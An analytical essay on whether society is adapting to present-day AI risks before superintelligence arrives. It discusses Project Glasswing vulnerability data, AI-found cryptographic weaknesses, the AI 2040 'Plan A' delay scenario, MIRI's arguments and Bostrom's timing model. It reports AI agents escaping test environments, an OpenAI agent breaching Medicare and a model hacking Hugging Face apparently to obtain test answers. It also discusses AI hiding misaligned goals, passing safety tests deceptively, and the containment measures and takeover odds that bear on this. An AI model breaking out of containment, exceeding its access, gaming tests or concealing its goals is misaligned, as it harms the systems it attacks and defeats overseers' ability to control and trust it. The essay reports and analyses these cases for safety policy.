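The forecasting claim is useful only if we can tell whether society is now failing to adapt to weaker AI. This is difficult because a good response can look like a failure while it is still under way. Someone studying American steamboats in 1850 would have seen a useless safety law and rising deaths, and could not have known that a much better law would pass two years later. The current level of harm is therefore a poor guide to how well society is adapting, and a better one is what people have done about each danger and how much time they had to do it.

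### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to a disaster into five stages. Someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation covers the last three stages. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence keeps dangerous use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

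Suppose terrorists want to use AI to shut down a city's power grid. Governments can agree to hunt down and prosecute people who do this, which is avoidance. The grid's operator can use AI to find and fix its own security holes, which is defence. Hospitals can keep backup generators, and engineers can rehearse restarting the grid, which are remedies. A city could therefore suffer a successful attack and still have adapted well, if the power came back within an hour and no patients died.

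To adapt repeatedly, a society has to identify each new risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. Carrying it out is often the hardest part. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They expect acting on AI risks to be harder still, because AI changes quickly and the route from use to harm is often indirect.

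### How much time is there?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to adapt to a dangerous AI capability. The buffer begins when people first see that the most advanced AI has the capability, or soon will, and ends when the capability is widely available.

The buffer ends because a fixed capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching last year's best costs less because chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that pace, a capability that initially cost $100 million would cost $100,000 six years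 later.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Keeping a given level of AI capability away from terrorists would become similarly intrusive, and would still fail.

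Six years would be a generous buffer, but attackers don't have to train a model themselves. They can wait for somebody to publish an open-weight model, or steal one. Roughly, then,

buffer = warning time + the shorter of (time until attackers can afford to build it, time until someone releases or leaks it)

If people see a capability coming three months ahead, and a comparable open-weight model appears nine months after the original, the buffer is one year. The falling cost of training makes no direct difference to attackers in this example. An extra month of warning lengthens the buffer as much as an extra month of delay, and Toner recommends both forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and holding back open releases for a while.

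In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the AI available to the public is "at most a few months" behind the best AI. Anthropic's estimate for Mythos was longer, at six to 18 months. The company began sharing Mythos with selected defenders in April 2026, and counted from then, that period ends between October 2026 and October 2027.

Toner limits this argument in two ways. She would not "particularly like our chances" if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also excludes the danger of losing control of AI itself. A buffer exists only because terrorists get a capability later than the company that invented it. An AI that escaped its makers' control would be dangerous from the start, so the only buffer would be whatever warning people had beforehand.

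### Restricting AI or preparing for it

Toner was arguing against Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists much as governments keep uranium from them. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences and have to report every resale. The chips could estimate their location by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if someone had smuggled them abroad. AI companies would guard their models against theft and train them to refuse dangerous requests.

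The case for this strategy is that attackers often have the advantage. Power and water companies may leave known security holes open for years, sometimes decades, because they can't interrupt service, their equipment only works with old software, or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one hole, so the defender has to close them all. In biology, a new virus can spread long before anyone has a vaccine. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, giving attackers and defenders the same AI mostly helps the attackers.

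In response to similar proposals, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium. The methods are well known, and rival countries can catch up within months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, require a licence for each release, and perhaps limit where AI researchers could work. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still undermine these restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Schools, hospitals and power companies would get help testing their defences, and sellers of synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. These measures would also protect people from attackers who don't use AI.

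But resilience requires action from many agencies and organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government's efforts have been "underwhelming". By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on policies that both camps support, such as audits of AI companies. They blame decades of accumulated procedure and too many people with the power to block a decision, which is very close to Hammond's diagnosis. Because their plan depends on competent government, it will not reassure someone who thinks government is becoming less capable.

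The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner wants some delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. Slow repairs are, if anything, a reason to prepare. If a water company needs ten years to replace its software, keeping an AI model secret for nine months won't give it enough time. It would do better to disconnect its oldest machines from the internet and practise running the plant by hand. Delay is most useful to defenders who can act quickly, and the events of 2026 give some idea of which ones can.

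### Finding security holes and fixing them

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations early access to Mythos so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, withholding the model from everyone else was a restriction, and the repairs were adaptation.

Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found with the model between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This was probably an undercount, since only some partners answered the survey. Anthropic gave no matching total for repairs, but individual companies seem to have done well at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Businesses using a weaker,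 publicly available Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has gone much worse. It runs inside a great many commercial products. One flaw that Mythos found, in a library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed that one. Anthropic's public ledger, as the security company VulnCheck has tracked it, suggests that most of the others are still open:

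| Open-source flaws | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 2,300 | About 5,100 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 9% | 4% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get a fix rate of 0.6%. That is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. More than half of the reports also first appeared in the ledger after early September, and the industry customarily allows 90 days for a repair. It is more worrying that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws in eight weeks, when about 2,100 were already waiting for a fix at the start.

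The ledger may well be missing repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that in September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as fixed, while the ledger listed 202. Anthropic says that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that the company was withholding the details. VulnCheck sells information about security flaws, so it isn't neutral either. But even if twice as many flaws had been fixed as the ledger lists, more than 90% of the reported flaws would still be open.

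The main obstacle is the human labour of confirming that each flaw is real, writing a repair and making sure it doesn't break anything. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It then began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves the work to people who were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

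So far the open flaws have done little damage. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That is reassuring about 2026, but less so about 2027, when attackers may have models as good as Mythos. The ledger also marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck suspects that other people found many of these flaws independently. If so, attackers could find them too.

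Glasswing has therefore succeeded where paid engineers control their own code, but has so far failed where volunteers maintain code that everyone else depends on, even though both groups had much the same warning and similar tools.

### The weakness in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography keeps payments and messages private by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so people have to switch to a different method because software repairs that keep the same one won't remove them.

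Fortunately, researchers had already spent years developing "post-quantum" cryptography because they feared that quantum computers would eventually break the older methods. The American standards for it use different mathematics, and the new findings don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for their most critical systems.

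Governments also reacted quickly. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Officials saw no immediate threat, though researchers expected the attacks to improve (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

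This is the best example yet of people using an adaptation buffer well. The companies looked for a dangerous capability before releasing the models, told the government what they found, and restricted access to it. The episode also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience, since a defence that people built against quantum computers turned out to work against AI.

But the switch has barely begun. If two of the world's richest software companies need until mid-2027, a small hospital or town council will probably need much longer. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the buffer is, because they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory, perhaps one that wouldn't tell anybody, could probably do the same. The switch also can't protect messages that have already been intercepted. The NSA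 warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, so a medical record sent in 2026 could become readable in 2030 even if the hospital changes its system next year.

### A late warning and a new law

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

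The break-in was a failure to control an AI system rather than a failure to adapt, so the three months of silence are more relevant here. A government can't respond to a risk it doesn't know about, which is why Bernardi and colleagues recommend systems for reporting AI incidents. If open-weight models are only a few months behind the best ones, a three-month delay could use up most of the time available to prepare for criminals using similar agents.

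The harm was small, but this case is more informative about superintelligence than most. An AI agent got access it shouldn't have had, and the authorities found out late. Both could happen again with a far more capable system. By November the government was planning tougher rules, so Australia may learn from the breach as South Korea did from MERS.

The European Union already has tougher rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Most of these powers restrict AI and so don't count as adaptation. The power to evaluate models does help a society adapt, because it gives officials information they would otherwise have to trust the companies to provide.

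The Commission has been slow to use its powers, but by mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law covers finished products but not the period when a company first discovers what its model can do, which might be the only period that matters for superintelligence.

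### Where adaptation is failing

These cases went wrong at different points:

| | Did people notice the danger in time? | Did they choose a sensible response? | Did they carry it out? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own software | Yes | Yes | Often, and quickly | Partial success |
| Open-source software | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all | Failure so far |
| Cryptography | Yes | Yes | Only just begun | Too early to judge |
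| The Medicare breach | Three months late | Still planning | Not yet | Failure to report, the rest too early |
| EU enforcement | Yes | Probably | Not yet | Too early to judge |
| American federal spending on resilience | Yes | Only in part | Very little by May 2026 | Failure so far |

American courts are a partial success, since they were still resolving AI-assisted lawsuits at the usual speed in 2025. AI's effects on jobs and GDP have so far been too small to test anyone's ability to adapt to them.

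In most of these cases people saw the danger in time and often knew what to do about it. When they failed, it was usually because they couldn't get thousands of separate organisations to act. South Korea's reforms after MERS were easier to coordinate because the government could make many of them itself.

A mixed record like this should change a forecast very little. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance of failing with superintelligence started at 30%, rose to 36.7% after a clear early failure and fell to 20% after a clear success. Someone who was 80% sure that the present record counted as failure would arrive at

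0.8 × 36.7% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 33%

Someone who was only 60% sure would be back at 30%, having learned nothing from the record overall.

### Grounds for optimism and pessimism

The best case for optimism is that AI could eventually make software much safer than ever. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that software is insecure largely because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to fix flaws. The computer scientist Donald Knuth stopped adding features to his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, so it now has almost none. If AI made programming almost free, every company could do both. A small hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install its updates and watch its network all night. Defenders also recovered from the early years of internet worms, when attackers briefly had the advantage.

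An optimist can add that the warnings of 2026 involved little harm, while societies have usually had to learn from far worse events. Attackers had exploited two of the flaws that VulnCheck linked to Anthropic, the Medicare breach had minor direct effects, and the companies found the weaknesses in cryptography before any known attack.

Glasswing is a problem for this view, because repairs stalled even though writing code was already cheap. The Hacker News also cites tests in which AI-written repairs introduced new flaws, so people still have to check them. Better models may solve this, and Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. But the essay on Windows on Theory accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, so the next year or two could be worse than the years after.

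The same essay also makes a good case for pessimism. It suggests that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of many problems, none of them catastrophic alone. In one scenario, voters blame AI for lost jobs and turn against it, and data centre construction slows. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the American government panics and bans new models from general sale, so only AI companies and the armed forces still have the best systems. China starts a secret programme of its own, and the race between the two countries becomes so tense that one is tempted to strike first. Each step is a poor adaptation to weaker AI, and together they leave frightened, secretive governments in control of superintelligence.

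According to the essay, extra time might not help, because governments responded to COVID-19 within weeks but have responded to climate change over decades. That comparison fits 2026 quite well. The weaknesses in cryptography appeared suddenly, were clearly described and had a known remedy, and official agencies on three continents urged action within days of one another. Unpaid maintainers and neglected hospital networks are slow, scattered problems that nobody in particular has to solve, and they have hardly improved. The damage to institutions that Hammond fears would also be slow and scattered, so the pessimistic reading is more convincing for his argument, even if the optimists turn out to be right about software.

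## Must society adapt before superintelligence is built?

Many of the hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers who need to adapt to the AI of 2026 have barely started. The prerequisite claim is that nobody can develop superintelligence safely until they finish. If this is true, companies should stop trying to build it for now. Few people who write about superintelligence fully accept the claim. Some want a long delay so that society can prepare. Others think society can prepare as each new model comes out, or that preparation would hardly help.

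### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The most detailed plan for a delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. The group presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, argues in Axios' *First look* that a delay "gives society more time to prepare".

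*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario year by year. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China. China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it got superintelligence first. Companies declare how many AI chips they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. For about six months nobody trains a new model, while engineers install devices that can detect whether a data centre is training one. People can keep using existing models.

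Research resumes in 2030, but governments slow it down whenever they aren't confident it is safe. Companies have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so outsiders can check for dangerous methods or hidden biases. The publications also let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which prevents any one of them from gaining overwhelming power.

The two governments also prepare for the deal to collapse. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. Neither country could defend these data centres in a crisis, so each would destroy its own computers to stop the other from capturing them. Without this arrangement, a failed deal could be worse than no deal, because both countries would start racing again with far more chips than they had in 2029.

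By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments stop making it more capable. They use huge numbers of these AI experts to work out how to control smarter AI. Around 2040 the governments are confident enough to continue to superintelligence.

### Upheaval during the delay

Plan A delays superintelligence but not most of the disruption from weaker AI. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from July 2026, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. In the revised version that Hamamoto read in October, 17% are in work in 2038. The government charges companies for permits to run computers and robots, and shares the money among all adults, who each get $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035.

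Kokotajlo expects people to be much richer but to find the period "very bewildering and scary". Old political parties and ideologies might disappear, and new ones that AI systems helped invent might spread.

Plan A would therefore make Hammond's premise true by treaty, because governments would arrange for economic upheaval to come before superintelligence. Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and "saved their own job for last", whereas they are now automating their own first. This applies the ordering claim to AI itself, and it makes sense if people learn to manage AI by using it in ordinary work. But it would also give society far more to adapt to. Under Plan A, most paid work would end over 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, which is less time than the 14 years Congress took to correct a bad steamboat law.

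James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, doubts that 50% growth in a year is realistic. He is probably right to doubt it, given how little AI had changed GDP by late 2026. But slower growth would make the delay easier to live through, and it wouldn't undermine the case for the deal.

### The authors' odds

The people behind Plan A don't expect governments to adopt it. They think the most likely outcome is a race at nearly full speed, at 25–50%. 80,000 Hours puts their estimate of the plan's chances at 5–20%, and Hamamoto found a range of 3–15% in a supplement to the scenario.

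They aren't confident that Plan A would work, either. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". His co-author Eli Lifland made a more detailed comparison, which Hamamoto reports:

| | Plan A | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates programming to AI that could take over | About 6 years | About 1 year |
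| Total work by safety researchers | 1 million years | 200 years |
| Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | 72% | 25% |
| Chance of a great future | 42% | 10% |

Lifland calls these rough guesses, and a 28% chance of takeover is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe. But the last column shows that even these advocates of delay don't accept the prerequisite claim. If superintelligence couldn't be safe without a prepared society, the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race would be zero. Lifland puts it at 25%, and his co-authors' estimates range from 10% to 55%.

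The table also suggests that most of the benefit comes from safety research. Plan A allows 5,000 times as much of it as a race does. Adapting to job losses or AI-written lawsuits helps much less directly, mainly by keeping the public willing to support the deal.

### Can an unprepared government carry out Plan A?

Plan A depends heavily on good government. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The crude limit therefore adds 30 percentage points, and carrying out the plan well adds another 45. The 95% is far above Lifland's 42%, perhaps because it assumes that governments do almost everything right.

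A badly run slowdown could do harm by using up the public's patience, letting rivals catch up, or producing years of safety research that soon becomes useless. For example, a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have produced many findings about kinds of AI systems that nobody now uses.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe is safe. This is most likely in the early years, before regulators have learned much. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 50% chance that the deal will break down or be seriously weakened within ten years.

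The order of events is a problem for Plan A, because it requires governments that have struggled with weaker AI to run one of the most demanding systems of regulation ever attempted, and to run it well almost from the start. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* responds with the example of COVID-19. Lockdowns and trillions of dollars in emergency payments seemed politically impossible in January 2020, but governments introduced them within months. A sufficiently frightening AI incident might make governments act just as quickly.

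This is a good reply to people who say governments would never agree to Plan A, but it doesn't show that governments would carry it out well. The United States acted quickly in 2020, yet it did worse than most rich countries after adjusting for age. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes the authors' hope that AI forecasting tools will improve political decisions. That may happen, but the tools would have to be good, and politicians would have to trust them, before the hardest decisions had to be made.

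Another objection is that governments couldn't hold AI at the level of human experts for years. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post expects people to lose control of millions of AI experts regardless of regulation. One of Plan A's authors replies that AI research would be public and closely regulated, and that an illegal project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. He gives such a project about a 10% chance of secretly reaching the level of top human experts before 2040.

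That works better against illegal projects than against a loss of control in legal data centres. In legal data centres, the plan relies on connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and on AI systems from different companies monitoring each other. These measures might contain an AI about as capable as the best human hackers, but Alexander acknowledges that they would not contain a superintelligence.

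Delaying superintelligence can't safely last forever. Alexander points out that the main American–Russian nuclear arms treaties held for decades but expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The falling cost of training also makes inspection harder, because inspectors could find a huge data centre but not every university computer.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. In September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that leading AI companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting that share to about 10% would slow the race considerably. This seems a better first step because it needs no treaty and would test whether the government can enforce a simple rule before it attempts a complicated one.

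### Releasing AI gradually

AI companies usually argue that society should adapt as AI improves. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it worried about misuse. But by 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported regular releases. He argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write regulations. They would not have that time if a company kept its models secret until it had built an extraordinarily capable one.

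OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it had once imagined AGI arriving in a single dramatic moment, but now saw it as one point in a long series of improving systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

There are good reasons for this view. Nobody could have worked out in 2019 exactly how chatbots would affect courts, and American judges have so far kept up with the extra lawsuits partly because the increase took a few years. Regular releases also reveal problems that a company's own staff would never think to test for. Plan A also argues that the public should have access to AI nearly as good as the best, to avoid a world in which only a few companies understand what is happening.

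The argument works only if each model is a modest step beyond the last. In the version of *AI 2040* where companies race, AI has made software research 25 times faster than today by the middle of 2030. If a company released a model every three months, each release would contain about six years of progress at today's pace. The release schedule would look as gradual as before, but a court or a hospital would have only three months to adjust to each of these larger changes.

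Some dangers also appear before release. 80,000 Hours describes an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown security holes to break out of a test environment. It then hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test. Slower public releases would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. The public also cannot adapt to systems that a company uses only for its own research.

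Gradual release is a good way for society to adapt to AI products, but it offers little protection against an intelligence explosion inside a company unless the company must also tell outsiders what its unreleased models can do.

### What can wait for superintelligence?

Even with a delay, governments won't have time for everything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, argue that people can leave many problems to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people intend, because it would solve them faster and better than people can now. A problem can't safely wait if it arrives before the superintelligence does, if the opportunity to solve it will close, or if the people in charge might not use the superintelligence's help.

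If AI does most of the work, society will have to decide how to share the income from it. How soon depends on whether most people lose their jobs before superintelligence is built. In Plan A, most Americans have lost their jobs several years before superintelligence, so waiting would leave them with nothing to live on. In a silent intelligence explosion, superintelligence would come before the job losses, so by this test alone the problem could wait.

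The chance to solve this problem could disappear on either path. Nobody yet knows which companies will end up with most of the money, so investors might accept a rule that takes a share from whichever ones do. Once one company was making trillions of dollars, it would know how much the rule would cost and could spend heavily to block it.

The help might go unused as well. A superintelligence could probably design an excellent tax system, but somebody would have to ask for one and then adopt it. If the superintelligence obeyed a president or chief executive who wanted to keep the money, its skill at designing taxes would make no difference.

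A law that entitles everyone to a share should come early, while ordinary people still have the power to demand it. The tax rate and the method of payment can wait, and probably should, because today's politicians would be guessing about an economy they have never seen. Most disease research could also wait without hurting preparation for superintelligence, although patients have good reason to want it now.

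These tests are a sensible way to choose among hundreds of possible preparations, and they explain why much adaptation isn't urgent. But they assume that the superintelligence will be aligned, and people who doubt this think the tests leave out the only problem that matters.

### When the first failure is final

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, thinks that adapting to weaker AI would do little to make superintelligence safe. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train an AI until it behaves well, but they don't write its goals directly or know what goals it has learned. Every test they run takes place while the AI is too weak to overpower humanity, so an AI with harmful goals may behave well only because it has no better option.

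At some point a company builds an AI that does have a better option. None of its predecessors faced that situation, so the methods that kept them safe have never been tested in it. If the methods fail, nobody is left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't reach after launch.

This is the most serious challenge to the forecasting and causal claims. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people in a country with excellent courts, secure hospitals and generous unemployment pay would die at the same time as everyone else.

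In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the first attempt with an AI capable of taking over has to succeed, but argues that people can learn something useful from experiments and failures before then. Similarly, the Apollo astronauts had to land on the Moon successfully at the first attempt, but engineers had spent years testing the parts of the mission that they could.

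How much researchers can learn depends on how similar the systems are. Alexander describes experiments in which researchers would deliberately create misaligned AI under tight security and watch what it did. If such a model hid its goals until it thought nobody was watching, they could find out which methods exposed it, then try those methods on a slightly more capable model, and so on. Even with such small steps, they wouldn't know in advance whether the methods would work on the first model that could really escape.

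*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, May 2026) helps to show how far good behaviour carries over from one situation to another. In experiments on older versions of Claude, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. When the model then faced fictional dilemmas itself in a test, its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

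Training the model directly on cases like those in the test was less successful, because it improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. A company that looked only at the test would have wrongly concluded that the two methods worked equally well.

By December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was describing the general picture less hopefully. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

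This supports Christiano against the strongest version of MIRI's view, because researchers found a kind of training that carried over and could tell it apart from a kind that didn't. It also gives MIRI good reason to worry, because if training often fails to carry over between two situations researchers can observe, nobody should be confident that it will carry over to one they can't safely create. None of the models in these experiments could have overpowered humanity, so neither publication tests MIRI's central claim directly.

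Kokotajlo wants to delay superintelligence but not to stop at today's models. He shares part of MIRI's concern, because a capable AI might notice that its goals differ from its makers' and hide this until it is too late to fix. Plan A therefore pauses AI development at the level of the best human experts. Models at that level should resemble superintelligence more than today's do, so what researchers learn from them is more likely to apply to it, but they are also more dangerous to study. MIRI would stop much earlier because it doesn't think anyone can find a level that is both informative and safe.

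Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computers needed to build it, and research into better algorithms. According to Hamamoto, Plan A was written by people who are sympathetic to a shutdown and think it might even be better than their own plan. They recommend Plan A because they expect a ban to collapse within a decade or so, leaving the world with less safety research than Plan A would have produced. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long governments can keep an agreement.

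Even on MIRI's view, society's response to weaker AI could matter indirectly, by making a ban more or less likely. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo reports that presidents often ignored the danger until an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then tried to shut everything down, usually too late. The group chose the rules of these games, so the results are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a society could learn the right lesson from an early failure and still not have enough time to act on it.

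### The price of waiting

Any delay in building superintelligence has a downside that is easy to overlook, because people would simply keep dying at the usual rate. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of the diseases that kill them. For this reason, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

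His simplest model considers only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

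which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

A 97% limit doesn't mean that people should accept a 97% risk if they could reduce it by waiting. Bostrom therefore also considers when to launch. Suppose that people die at a constant rate m₀ before superintelligence and at a much lower rate m₁ after it, and that safety research reduces the current risk p at a rate k. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

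k × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how fast the risk is falling, and the right side is roughly the rate at which people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. With Bostrom's life expectancies, m₀ is 2.5% a year. At a current risk of 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least about two percentage points.

The best delay then depends on how quickly research makes superintelligence safer:

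| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is short when safety research progresses quickly, because the risk soon becomes small. It can also be short when progress is slow, because waiting achieves too little. Bostrom finds that if the risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. MIRI's view of today's methods is close to this case.

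In the more realistic versions of the model, safety improves at different speeds before and after AGI is built. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many versions, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

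Bostrom also considers safety tests for developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test, so the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. He stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

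Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who haven't been born yet, and says he will consider them in later work. If the aim is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths from old age are no longer a reason to hurry, since new people replace those who die. The only remaining reason is the state risk from other dangers. If that risk is 0.2% a year, the invented figure from the earlier worked example, and the starting risk of 20% falls by a fifth each year, the best delay rises from about 3 years to about 14.

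People who care only about those now alive might also reject the 97% limit. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he allows for this caution, the best delays become somewhat longer. Many people would also give up some years of life so that their children or culture could continue, and a total of life-years doesn't count this preference.

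Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that patients choose their own operations, whereas a few companies would choose for everyone when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Bostrom hopes for rapid safety progress, but Kokotajlo thinks that solving alignment will probably take more than a year even after AGI exists, and that human researchers working alone might need more than a decade. Kokotajlo also worries about AI that hides its failures. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them might pass every one, and the best policy in the model would then be to launch it quickly.

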